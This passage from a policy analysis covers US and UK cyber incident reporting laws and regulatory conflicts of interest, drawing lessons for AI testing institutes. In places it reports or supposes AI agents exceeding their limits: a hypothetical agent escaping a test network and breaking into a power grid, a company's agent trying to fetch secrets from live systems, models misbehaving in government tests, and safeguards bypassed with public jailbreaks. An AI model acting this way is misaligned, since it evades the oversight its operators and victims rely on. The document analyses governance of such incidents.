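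Companies therefore had free help, legal protection and an adviser that couldn't fine them. If the candor argument is right, they should have talked under these conditions, and to some extent they did. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, credits the 2015 law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted American telecoms networks. Her law firm advises companies that rely on the law.

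But the government still lacked a clear picture of attacks on American networks. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the move to compulsory reporting back to two attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. In 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and the company shut down a major fuel pipeline. Colonial told the FBI but not CISA. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told a Senate committee that the FBI had brought his agency in.

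Colonial had little to fear from either body, because the FBI was looking for its attackers. The case suggests that a company won't necessarily call an adviser just because the adviser can't punish it. The 2015 law may also have protected the wrong thing. It encouraged companies to share clues about attackers, but a company that had left a weakness open still had to worry about customers and investors finding out.

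### What the 2022 Act requires

Congress responded with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Its text, in GovInfo's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), requires a covered organisation to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. The organisation must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to report. Where applicable, the incident report must describe the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences in place, and include any information that identifies the attackers. The organisation must preserve relevant data and send updates until it has resolved the incident.

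CIRCIA's deadline starts running when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has happened. Unlike the time limit for the aviation waiver, it does not run from when the company should have known. This gives companies some room to avoid finding out about an attack, because a company that never examines its logs may not come to believe that one has happened.

CISA's director may ask a company for information if there is reason to believe it has not reported an incident. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena. If the company defies the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce it. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

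If a power company concludes at 9 a.m. on a Monday that hackers have entered its network, its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it misses the deadline and CISA writes to it immediately, CISA can issue a subpoena from 9 a.m. on Sunday. The Act sets no fine for a late report, although it requires CISA to write procedures for other sanctions, such as barring a company from government contracts. For many companies, the more serious consequence of not reporting would be losing the legal protection that comes with it.

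### What the government can do with a report

Within 24 hours, CISA must pass each report to other federal agencies, including those responsible for the relevant sector. Some of these agencies are also regulators, so a CIRCIA report, unlike the reports that NASA passes on, may reach a regulator with the company's name attached. The company is protected mainly by a restriction on how the report can be used.

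Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use information obtained "solely through reporting directly to the Agency" (CISA) to regulate or take enforcement action against the company that reported it. The restriction does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its reporting requirements by reporting to CISA. Regulators may also use the reports when they write new cybersecurity rules.

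| How officials learned the facts | Can a regulator use them against the company? |
|---|---|
| The company reported to CISA, and officials have no other source | No, unless the regulator accepts CISA reports in place of its own |
| The company missed the deadline but answered CISA's first request | No, with the same exception |
| The company answered only after a subpoena | Yes, if CISA's director decides that the facts may justify a case and passes them on |
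| The regulator learned them from the press, a customer or its own inquiry | Yes |

This gives a company that has missed the deadline a strong reason to answer CISA's first letter. If it waits for a subpoena, the director can send the company's answers to a regulator or a prosecutor, who may use them in a case.

The word "solely" lets regulators use the same facts if they learn them another way. A company may have to tell investors about a serious breach, and a hospital may have to tell its patients. A regulator that reads either notice can open an investigation and demand logs. CIRCIA also lacks the aviation rule's explicit ban on using information "derived from" a report, so a regulator might try to use a report as a lead. The company would probably argue that anything found this way came solely from its report.

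Protection from private lawsuits is also narrow. The liability section, as published by GovInfo, covers only lawsuits based solely on the submission of a report. Customers whose data hackers stole can still sue the company for weak security. The Act keeps the report and any drafts the company wrote only to prepare it out of evidence, but not the company's ordinary records.

CIRCIA works differently when the attacker is an AI agent, because the victim's report could be used against the agent's developer. Suppose the company whose system the developer's agent entered in the invented case runs a power grid. It would have to report the break-in if it was substantial, and identify the developer if it had worked out who was responsible. The use restriction protects the company that reports, so a regulator could use the report against the developer. Prosecutors could use it too, since the Act allows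 them to pursue an offence arising out of a reported incident.

The developer would probably have no duty to report, because CIRCIA places that duty on organisations that experience an incident, not on those that cause one. The Act also would not require anyone to report an agent's failed attempt to enter the power company's system, because its definition of a cyber incident excludes events that put a system in imminent danger without compromising it. Companies may report these near misses voluntarily.

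### The unfinished rule

None of these duties applies yet, because CISA must first issue a rule that defines who has to report and what counts as a substantial incident. In April 2024 it published a proposal, which it estimated would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and information technology, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The proposal would cover any organisation in those sectors above the government's size limit for small businesses. It would also cover some types of organisation, such as hospitals and certain defence contractors, whatever their size, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

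In the proposal, CISA put the total cost at about $2.6 billion over 11 years, with industry paying about $1.4 billion of it. Industry's share averages roughly $400 a year for each organisation, but that average is misleading because a company that suffers a serious attack would spend far more than one that only has to read the rule.

Companies objected to the number of organisations covered and to a definition of "incident" that they said would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that they worried about how much sensitive information the reports would contain. They also complained of duplication. About 72,000 of the covered organisations are defence contractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department. The Act allows CISA to accept reports made to another agency if the two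 agencies have an agreement, but officials had given few details of progress on these agreements by June 2026.

Members of Congress disagreed about what CISA should do next. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and said he was glad of the delay, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). He had wanted one reporting system to replace the many existing ones, and feared that CISA was adding another. The House Appropriations Committee, also led by Republicans, urged CISA to finish promptly.

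CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. Its four days of public meetings in June drew more than 1,200 participants, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). On 1 October it sent a final rule to the White House for review. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November and that the rule's contents and starting date were unknown. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that a lot of attention had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

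### Lapses and cuts before the rule

The duty to report incidents has not yet taken effect, so it can hardly explain how well the voluntary system has worked since 2025. Other changes might have weakened that system, such as Congress repeatedly letting the 2015 information-sharing law expire.

The law expired during the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. A further extension ran until 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House had passed a renewal until 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but that the Senate had not begun to debate its version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee,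 has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech.

The first lapse seems to have done little immediate harm. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) describes the lapse's effect on sharing as limited, though it gives no figures. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections, and the February renewal did apply retroactively. But a company deciding what to share during a lapse couldn't be sure that a renewal would come or that it would be retroactive.

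Industry associations warned that a later lapse would be more serious because it would endanger Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse that helps companies find and fix software weaknesses, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The associations were lobbying for renewal, so they had reason to stress the danger. CIRCIA's own protections are in a separate law that does not expire.

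In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let officials and companies discuss weaknesses together without the public access that federal law normally requires for advisory meetings. Companies could still send threat indicators to CISA, but they had lost a protected forum for discussing them with officials and each other.

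CISA also lost about a third of its staff during 2025. Staff cuts leave fewer people to carry out assessments, answer calls and warn other potential victims, though they don't change a company's legal risk. A company might stop contacting CISA because it no longer gets useful help, even if it still trusts the agency to keep a secret.

### Britain's separate adviser

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes guidance and helps organisations recover from attacks, but it can't fine them. Sector regulators enforce the cybersecurity rules for essential services, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the duty to keep personal data secure.

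The NCSC, which advises organisations, and the ICO, which can fine them, published an agreement in 2023 that connects their jobs without merging them. The NCSC promised not to pass on what an organisation tells it about an incident unless the organisation consents. To encourage cooperation with the NCSC, the ICO agreed to consider lower penalties for organisations that work with it. In March 2025 the ICO fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million after a ransomware attack, about half of the £6.09 million it had first proposed, and gave the company's engagement with the NCSC as one of its reasons for the reduction.

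The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make reporting faster. As the government introduced it in November 2025, the Bill would require an organisation it covers to send its regulator an initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC at the same time. Because the regulator would already have the report, the organisation would have no reason to worry about the NCSC passing it on. It could still talk to the NCSC more freely afterwards about what went wrong.

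This arrangement has gaps because each regulator covers only its own part of the economy. Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the Bill applies to only 12 infrastructure sectors. The government opposed the proposal, according to Mondaq.

### AI incidents and near misses

Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October 2026 that the government was considering how the Bill could deal with AI agents that act beyond their instructions. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) listed near-miss reporting and ways to understand AI incidents "so lessons are shared". He also said that the NCSC, AISI and the department for digital policy were planning how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. He didn't say whether AI developers would have to report incidents, or only the victims.

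A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so many practical details were still undecided.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, focuses on the power's trigger, an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. The two accounts may be compatible, since the government could have wide powers that it can use only after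 certain incidents.

On either account, the government could demand answers from a developer, but neither describes a duty on developers to report problems without being asked. Miller also writes that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His company, which monitors AI agents, found that one of its own agents had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before the company's defences stopped it. Miller has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but reports of events like this could warn other companies.

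If only victims had to report, the government would miss break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. It could also miss failed escapes from test environments, which may have no victim. Requiring developers to report would help only if they also monitored their agents. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that reporting rules would need to come with oversight of what agents do while they are running, and he cited OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case.

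### Whether CISA can stay trusted

Emil Sayegh, the head of the security firm CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that CIRCIA would turn CISA into "a meaningful enforcement authority". That may overstate the change, since CISA could compel information but still could not fine a company for weak security. An adviser that can only compel information could probably keep the trust of companies that report on time, because CIRCIA limits what regulators can do with their reports.

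The free assessments may suffer more. CISA's director can start asking questions based on any "information in the possession of the Federal Government", which seems to include what CISA's own staff notice while helping a company. A company that suspects an old, unreported break-in might therefore not invite them in. CISA could reduce this risk by keeping its assessors' files from the staff who pursue missing reports, but the provision on the director's questions does not require it to.

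The rule's first years should provide better evidence. CISA must brief congressional leaders every month on how many required and how many voluntary reports it has received, and it must publish how many subpoenas it issues each year. If voluntary reports held steady after the rule took effect, that would suggest an adviser can demand some information without losing what companies share voluntarily. A fall would be harder to interpret, because companies might also be reacting to the lapses in the 2015 law or to the help they no longer get from a smaller agency.

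## Conflicts between advising an industry and policing it

An adviser that companies trust may learn more from them, but it may also become reluctant to criticise them. In the extreme case, which political scientists call regulatory capture, a regulator starts to act for the companies it oversees instead of for the public. Several conflicts of interest can push an agency in that direction, and putting advice and enforcement in separate bodies helps with some of them much more than with others.

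### Four conflicts of interest

Officials may have to judge a safeguard they helped design. Suppose government testers get round a model's safeguards in ten minutes and show the developer how. The developer fixes the fault on their advice, and the same testers then need five hours. If they must now judge whether the safeguards are good enough, a "no" would reflect badly on their own advice. Another team might try a different method and need only twenty minutes. Giving enforcement to a separate body removes this conflict only if the enforcer runs its own tests rather than relying on the advisers' results.

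Officials may also go easy on a company because they need its cooperation. A tester who criticises a developer in public may get worse access to its next model, whereas an enforcer that can compel access depends less on the developer's goodwill. Splitting the two jobs therefore tends to move this conflict to the testing body, and may make it worse because the testers no longer have any legal powers.

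Some agencies have to both promote an industry and restrain it. Strict rules can slow an industry's growth, so an official who does one job well may seem to be failing at the other. Splitting the agency in two takes this conflict out of it, but the minister, president or legislature that controls both bodies' budgets then has to decide how much growth to give up for safety.

Finally, officials may come from the companies they examine or hope to work for them later. Separating testing from enforcement does not reduce this conflict, because both require people who understand the technology, and many of those people work in the industry. Rules about selling shares, or about waiting before taking a job with a developer, address the conflict more directly but make it harder to recruit.

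### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the commission's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs.

President Ford signed the law that split the AEC on 11 October 1974, and its two successors opened the following January, according to an official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development of nuclear power. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

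Congress was responding to years of complaints rather than to an inquiry into a particular disaster, so the case is better evidence of what both sides believed than of how much harm the conflict had done. The NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight", but the agency is hardly a neutral judge, since the split created it.

Japan announced a similar change after the Fukushima meltdown of 2011. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the government said it would move regulation to the Environment Ministry. In *Structured to Fail?*, a doctoral dissertation on American regulators that have other missions, Carrigan (2012) notes how closely this resembled the American remedy of 35 years earlier. Governments evidently find this remedy attractive after a failure, but that doesn't show that it works.

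### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest oil spill in US history.

President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it also found federal oversight inadequate. Its report said the Minerals Management Service had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

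The commission blamed other problems besides the conflict. KUNC (2011) reported that Graham also called the regulators "consistently outmatched" and that the commission recommended paying enough to attract top technical staff. According to ARCUS, MMS's funding had stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling. A separate safety agency with the same budget would still have struggled to assess a well under 5,000 feet of water.

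The Interior Department moved revenue collection to its own office in 2010 and divided leasing and safety between two bureaus in 2011. On 10 July 2026, it merged the two bureaus again but kept revenue collection separate. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says that having two bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems and made coordination harder.

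The order also claims that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the way the department had organised MMS. It omits that the national commission also called for "fundamental reform" of the structure of oversight. The order presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which gives the new bureau an explicit reason to favour production. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated oversight after the spill have warned that safety could suffer. It is too early to know whether they are right.

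Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission by statute, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which that statute created, still exists more than fifty years later. An interior secretary divided the Minerals Management Service by order, so a later secretary could undo most of the division by issuing another order.

### The FAA and Boeing

People working for Boeing did part of the regulator's job on the 737 MAX. Good Morning America explains that, under a programme required by Congress, the FAA delegates some aircraft certification work to companies such as Boeing, whose "authorized representatives" check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf.

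Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's majority staff wrote the report for its Democratic leaders, so it is official but not bipartisan.

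The committee found that some of Boeing's representatives had not told the FAA about safety concerns. Business Jet Traveler describes instances in which a representative raised a concern within Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. These representatives had to judge the work of the company their careers depended on.

FAA managers also overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In those cases, the FAA's experts could judge independently, but their managers did not act on that judgment. An independent testing institute could face the same problem if the regulator receiving its findings had reasons to ignore them.

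Separating the FAA's advice from its enforcement would probably not have prevented these failures. The FAA would have had to take some of the certification work back from Boeing or check it more closely, and either would have required more engineers. An AI enforcer that relied on developers' own test results would be in a similar position.

Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". Such a finding is awkward for any regulator, especially one that helped write the standard. The regulator can fault a company for breaking the standard without admitting any mistake of its own, but if the company met the standard and people still died, the regulator has to ask whether the standard was wrong.

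### How regulators with other missions perform

Three failures can't show whether agencies with several missions generally do worse, because nobody holds an inquiry when such an agency works well. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies. He used scores from a White House programme that ran from 2002 to 2008, in which budget officials and the agencies rated how well government programmes met their goals.

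Thirty-eight of the agencies were regulators that also had another job. They scored 47.9 on average, compared with 56.9 for the other 106, which either only regulated or did not regulate at all. If the two groups performed equally well, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan accounted for the agencies' budgets and either their political leanings or the departments they belonged to.

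This supports the case for separation, but the details fit less well with the usual explanation, which is that agencies neglect regulation in favour of their other work. If they did, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower than the rest, but the averages were almost identical, at 49.0 for regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the others. Some agencies may have neglected regulation while others neglected their other work, which would cancel out in the averages, but there is no general sign that agencies neglect regulation.

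Carrigan also tested whether employees were confused about their agency's goals. In a federal survey, 29% of employees at the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. This difference explained only part of the gap in performance.

His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies. An AI agency would face this conflict if it helped a developer fix a model and then fined the developer over that model. But the conflict would be milder than the one at MMS, because advice and enforcement both aim to make models safer, while selling drilling leases does not make drilling safer.

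The scores are seriously flawed as a measure of safety because an agency can meet its annual targets without being prepared for a rare disaster. In 2005, White House assessors rated MMS's offshore safety programme "Effective" and gave it 78% for results, according to *Detailed Information on the Minerals Management Service*. They noted that no platform had spilled more than 1,000 barrels since MMS began work in 1982. Five years later, more than four million barrels spilled into the Gulf. Preventing rare disasters is also a large part of what governments want from AI testers.

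The assessors did mark MMS down for never having had a comprehensive independent review, which looks more important now than it probably did in 2005. The Bush administration's officials also gave higher scores to more conservative agencies, and Carrigan had to correct for this.

### What a split can cost

Even if agencies with several missions reliably performed worse than agencies with fewer, that would not prove that splitting an agency improves performance. Congress may give several missions to agencies that already have harder problems. And if the missions depend on the same information, the separated agencies may do worse than the original.

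Carrigan argues that missions can conflict even when the daily tasks behind them help each other. Officials who sell drilling leases want more oil, and officials who regulate drilling want fewer accidents, but both need to know about the wells and the seabed. He draws on economists such as Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that one organisation should usually do tasks that help each other, but management writers such as Peter Drucker advised giving an organisation a narrow purpose. A split helps if the harm from conflicting missions outweighs the benefit of keeping the tasks together, and in Carrigan's mathematical model neither design is better in every case.

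The history of MMS shows the drawback of dividing the work between agencies. Before 1982, two agencies shared the management of offshore oil, and they coordinated so badly that the Interior Department created MMS to combine their work. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* reports that even shortly before the spill, reformers wanted to bring more of the work together. In less than fifty years, the department has merged leasing with safety, split them and merged them again, each time partly to correct the faults of the previous arrangement.

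Separating functions within an agency involves a similar trade-off. MMS's revenue collectors already worked apart from its safety regulators, with different skills and few links between their computer systems. Carrigan thinks this separation makes it unlikely that the desire for revenue corrupted safety inspection, which contradicts part of what Graham said. But the separation also made it hard for the safety regulators to give the revenue collectors the data they needed.

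Leasing and safety regulation were much closer together, so a conflict between them was more plausible. Some MMS scientists told reporters anonymously that managers routinely overruled their warnings about environmental risks. MMS began discussing safety-management systems with oil companies in 1991, but the resulting industry standard became compulsory only after the agency's break-up in 2010.

Carrigan blames politicians more than the agency's design for this leniency. From the mid-1990s, presidents, members of Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. Congress also increased funding for revenue collection, which was performing badly, at the expense of the offshore programme, which attracted little criticism. A separate safety bureau would have answered to the same politicians and needed money from the same Congress.

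That explanation does not excuse MMS's design, because an agency with only a safety mission might have resisted the pressure for longer, or at least made the disagreement visible. When leasing and safety officials work in the same agency, its director can settle their disputes privately. Officials from separate agencies may have to argue in front of a minister, which gives outsiders a better chance to notice if safety concerns are overruled.

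### AI testers judging their own advice

AISI advises the developers whose later models it tests. If its advice helped make safeguards harder to bypass from one model generation to the next, AISI has an interest in treating that improvement as important. CAISI's agreements with developers are meant to improve products, so it too has a reason to find that products have improved.

An overly favourable result might mislead ministers or the public, but it would not let a developer escape a fine, because neither institute currently decides whether a company has obeyed the law. Such a result would matter more if a regulator began to treat the institutes' findings as proof of safety. An institute could reduce the risk fairly cheaply by having people who had not advised the developer test the repaired safeguard.

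The EU's AI Office has a similar conflict over its code of practice, because it organised the writing of the code and now judges whether the developers that signed it are keeping their commitments. If a signatory followed every measure in the code and its agent still broke into a hospital's computers, the Office would have to consider whether its own code was too weak, much as the FAA had to reconsider rules that the 737 MAX had satisfied.

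Moving the Office's testers to another body would leave this conflict in place if the new body still measured models against the same code. The Office's scientific panel offers a better check, because it can raise an alert about a model's risks even if the developer has followed the code. The panel's members would need to be independent enough of the code's drafting to criticise it.

### Promotion and recruitment

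The AI Office also promotes the industry it supervises, which looks like the combination of roles that Congress ended at the Atomic Energy Commission. Moving the promotional work elsewhere in the European Commission would let the Office's staff concentrate on oversight, but the same commissioners would still decide whether to fine a developer and how hard to push for growth in Europe's AI industry.

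The American and British institutes don't regulate developers, but they belong to departments with economic goals. An institute inside a department that wants its national industry to succeed may find it easier to publish a worrying finding about a foreign model than about a domestic one. Neither institute's published work is enough to show whether this happens.

Staff conflicts of interest are hard to deal with. Collin Burns, CAISI's director for four days, gave up his Anthropic shares, but the White House reportedly still worried about his ties to the company. An official who sells shares in a developer no longer has a financial interest in its success, but may still have friends there and habits of thought learned there.

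AISI also recruits from developers. According to an opinion column in Mint, its technical staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from universities and safety organisations, and many took a pay cut to join. Accepting lower pay suggests that they care about the work, but it also means that a developer could later offer them a large raise, so some might be reluctant to offend a possible employer.

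Nobody has shown that these ties have changed a test result. A ban on hiring from developers would remove some of them, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how companies build and test the most capable models. Paying technical staff properly, as the oil commission advised, might help more because it would narrow the gap between their salaries and what developers offer.

The scandals at the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) suggest that organisational separation would do little about close ties between officials and industry. Between 2008 and 2010, the Interior Department's inspector general reported serious ethical failings at MMS, including some employees who had become far too close to people in the oil industry. Many of the worst cases came from a royalty-collection programme that was already well separated from drilling regulation.

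### Capture without powers

Developers have reason to capture a testing institute even if it cannot punish them, because they benefit from favourable evaluations. They also control access to the models the institute needs to test. The AI Office can demand access to a company's model even during a dispute, but AISI and CAISI have no equivalent right, so they have more reason to avoid disputes with developers.

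The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) described how much control developers had over access to their models in AISI's first months, when most leading companies were withholding early access. When developers did grant access, testers could usually send prompts to a model but not see its training data. AISI's access has improved greatly since then. Many evaluators also told the Ada Lovelace researchers that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators, though this complaint covered testing inside companies as well as by governments.

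Analysts have criticised the first AI safety institutes for ties to industry that might threaten their impartiality, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a report on the institutes. The criticism concerns a risk and is not evidence that any institute has softened a finding.

Some of AISI's work counts against the suspicion. Press reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had misbehaved in AISI's tests must have been unwelcome to the company. But a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capabilities. A finding that a developer had ignored AISI's advice would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

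Outsiders would have trouble noticing if AISI went easy on a developer. Its advice to companies is mostly private, and Mint reports that its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The agreements protect developers' secrets and help AISI get access, but they could also stop a tester from telling the public that a manager had toned down a result.

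## The case for putting testers and enforcers together

Conflicts of interest give governments a reason to keep testing and enforcement apart. The main argument for joining them is about competence. Officials who challenge a developer's account of its own model need to understand the model well and be able to examine it. The argument makes three claims:

1. An enforcer that cannot test a model has to believe what the company says about it.
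2. A tester that cannot compel a company sees only what the company chooses to show.
3. There are too few skilled evaluators to staff two bodies.

### Testers, powers and scarce staff

In the invented case, the developer might tell a regulator that the agent escaped because someone had misconfigured the test network, and that engineers have since fixed the mistake. If the regulator had its own testers, they could run the agent in a properly configured network and see whether it still escaped. Without them, the regulator could ask for more documents, but the developer would write those too.

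A regulator could instead commission the test from an institute or a private laboratory, much as police forces send samples to forensic laboratories. This works well when officials know what to ask for, but badly when a developer keeps offering new technical excuses, because someone at the regulator has to recognise a bad excuse and think of a test that would expose it. A regulator that outsources its testing therefore still needs a few staff who are able to run the tests themselves.

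The legal power to demand access, which the AI Office has, helps testers because a developer that grants access voluntarily can choose which version of the model they test and when. But a government can give testers this power without also letting them impose fines, as the US does with the NTSB's accident investigators. The need for compulsory access is therefore a better argument for giving testers more power than for merging them with enforcers.

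Voluntary testing can also produce results a developer would rather not see. In 2024 the US institute tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and got round its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recounts. The article argues for a permanent institute that companies use voluntarily, and compares it to NIST's tests of facial recognition software. Companies have submitted software for those tests since 2017, and NIST ranks it by accuracy to help buyers choose. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has much less reason to take part than one that expects a good ranking.

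The shortage of qualified evaluators is a harder argument to dismiss. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US could need hundreds of people for evaluations, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Suppose a country can recruit 60 evaluators, six of whom understand biological weapons. If it splits them equally between an institute and a regulator, each gets three of these specialists, and one resignation could delay a test.

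The country could keep its pool of skills by leaving all 60 testers at the institute and lending them to the regulator for its cases. But separation is supposed to encourage developers to be candid with the institute, and the borrowed testers would know what developers had told it in confidence. Developers might then trust the institute less and be less open with it.

A merger might also make recruitment harder. Some researchers who would take a pay cut to study new models may not want to spend months preparing evidence for lawyers. Nobody has measured how many would turn down the job for that reason. Better pay could ease the shortage of researchers whether or not the bodies merge.

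### How American regulators caught Volkswagen

The Volkswagen case is probably the best-known example of a regulator using its own laboratory tests to challenge a company's explanations. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that weakened the emission controls during normal driving but left them working during official tests. The company needed certificates from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell the cars in the US, and approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell them in California. Both agencies could test cars and refuse approval.

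A team from West Virginia University and a non-governmental organisation, the International Council on Clean Transportation, noticed the problem before either agency did. They measured emissions on the road and published their results in 2014, showing that the cars polluted far more than they did in the laboratory. EPA (2015) credits this work with raising the questions that led both agencies to investigate.

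Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for repair in December 2014. CARB then tested the recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road and found that the repair had made little difference. It kept testing, and none of the company's explanations accounted for the results. The agencies told Volkswagen they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions properly.

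Volkswagen officials admitted to the defeat device in early September 2015, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation, and CARB gave the company 45 business days to propose a recall. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Justice Department sued over nearly 600,000 vehicles in January 2016, and that the EPA stopped sales of the 2016 diesels by refusing to certify them.

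The outside researchers found the discrepancy. The agencies had approved affected cars for seven model years, from 2009 to 2015, so combining testing and enforcement had not been enough to detect the fraud. American regulators had caught other manufacturers using defeat devices in the 1990s, but the EPA did not add a search for such devices to its routine checks until 25 September 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen.

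The agencies' own tests ruled out the innocent explanations. Without a laboratory, CARB would have had to accept that the recall had worked or ask the university to check. Volkswagen probably confessed mainly because the agencies controlled sales. It had known about the discrepancy for more than a year and confessed only when it could not get its new models certified. A separate laboratory could have run the same tests and passed the results to the EPA, but each of the several rounds of excuses and retests would have been slower if two organisations had first had to agree on what to test.

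The researchers also had access to the product, since anyone could get hold of a diesel Volkswagen and drive it. Outsiders lack that access to an unreleased AI model, so if official tests miss something before release, there may be nobody else who can catch it.

### Europe's divided approval system

European authorities had many of the same facts for longer but acted on them less. A manufacturer needed "type approval" for a new car model from one national authority, and that approval was valid across the EU. The manufacturer could choose which country's authority to use and which technical service would run the tests, and it paid for the work. An authority or technical service that tested more strictly than its rivals risked losing customers.

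The European Parliament set up an inquiry after the scandal. Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017), in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, record that the European Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in tests. Scientists at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre confirmed this from 2010–2011, and their 2013 report discussed the possible use of defeat devices. Yet no European authority searched for defeat devices before September 2015. For type approval, the authorities and technical services ran only the standard laboratory test, which could not reveal a defeat device by itself.

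This supports the claim that testers need someone with power to act on their results. It is weaker support for a merger, because the Joint Research Centre's scientists and the officials who wrote the vehicle rules already worked for the Commission, and the inquiry still found that better coordination between them could have speeded up new tests. The national authorities, which did have power over approvals, were separate organisations.

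Gieseke and Gerbrandy also blame a lack of expertise. People from the car industry made up more than half of the working group that developed the new road test, partly because the Commission's departments had too few technical experts of their own. The inquiry found that the industry's representatives had repeatedly delayed the work by reopening settled questions. Officials who understood the measurements better might have been able to overrule them.

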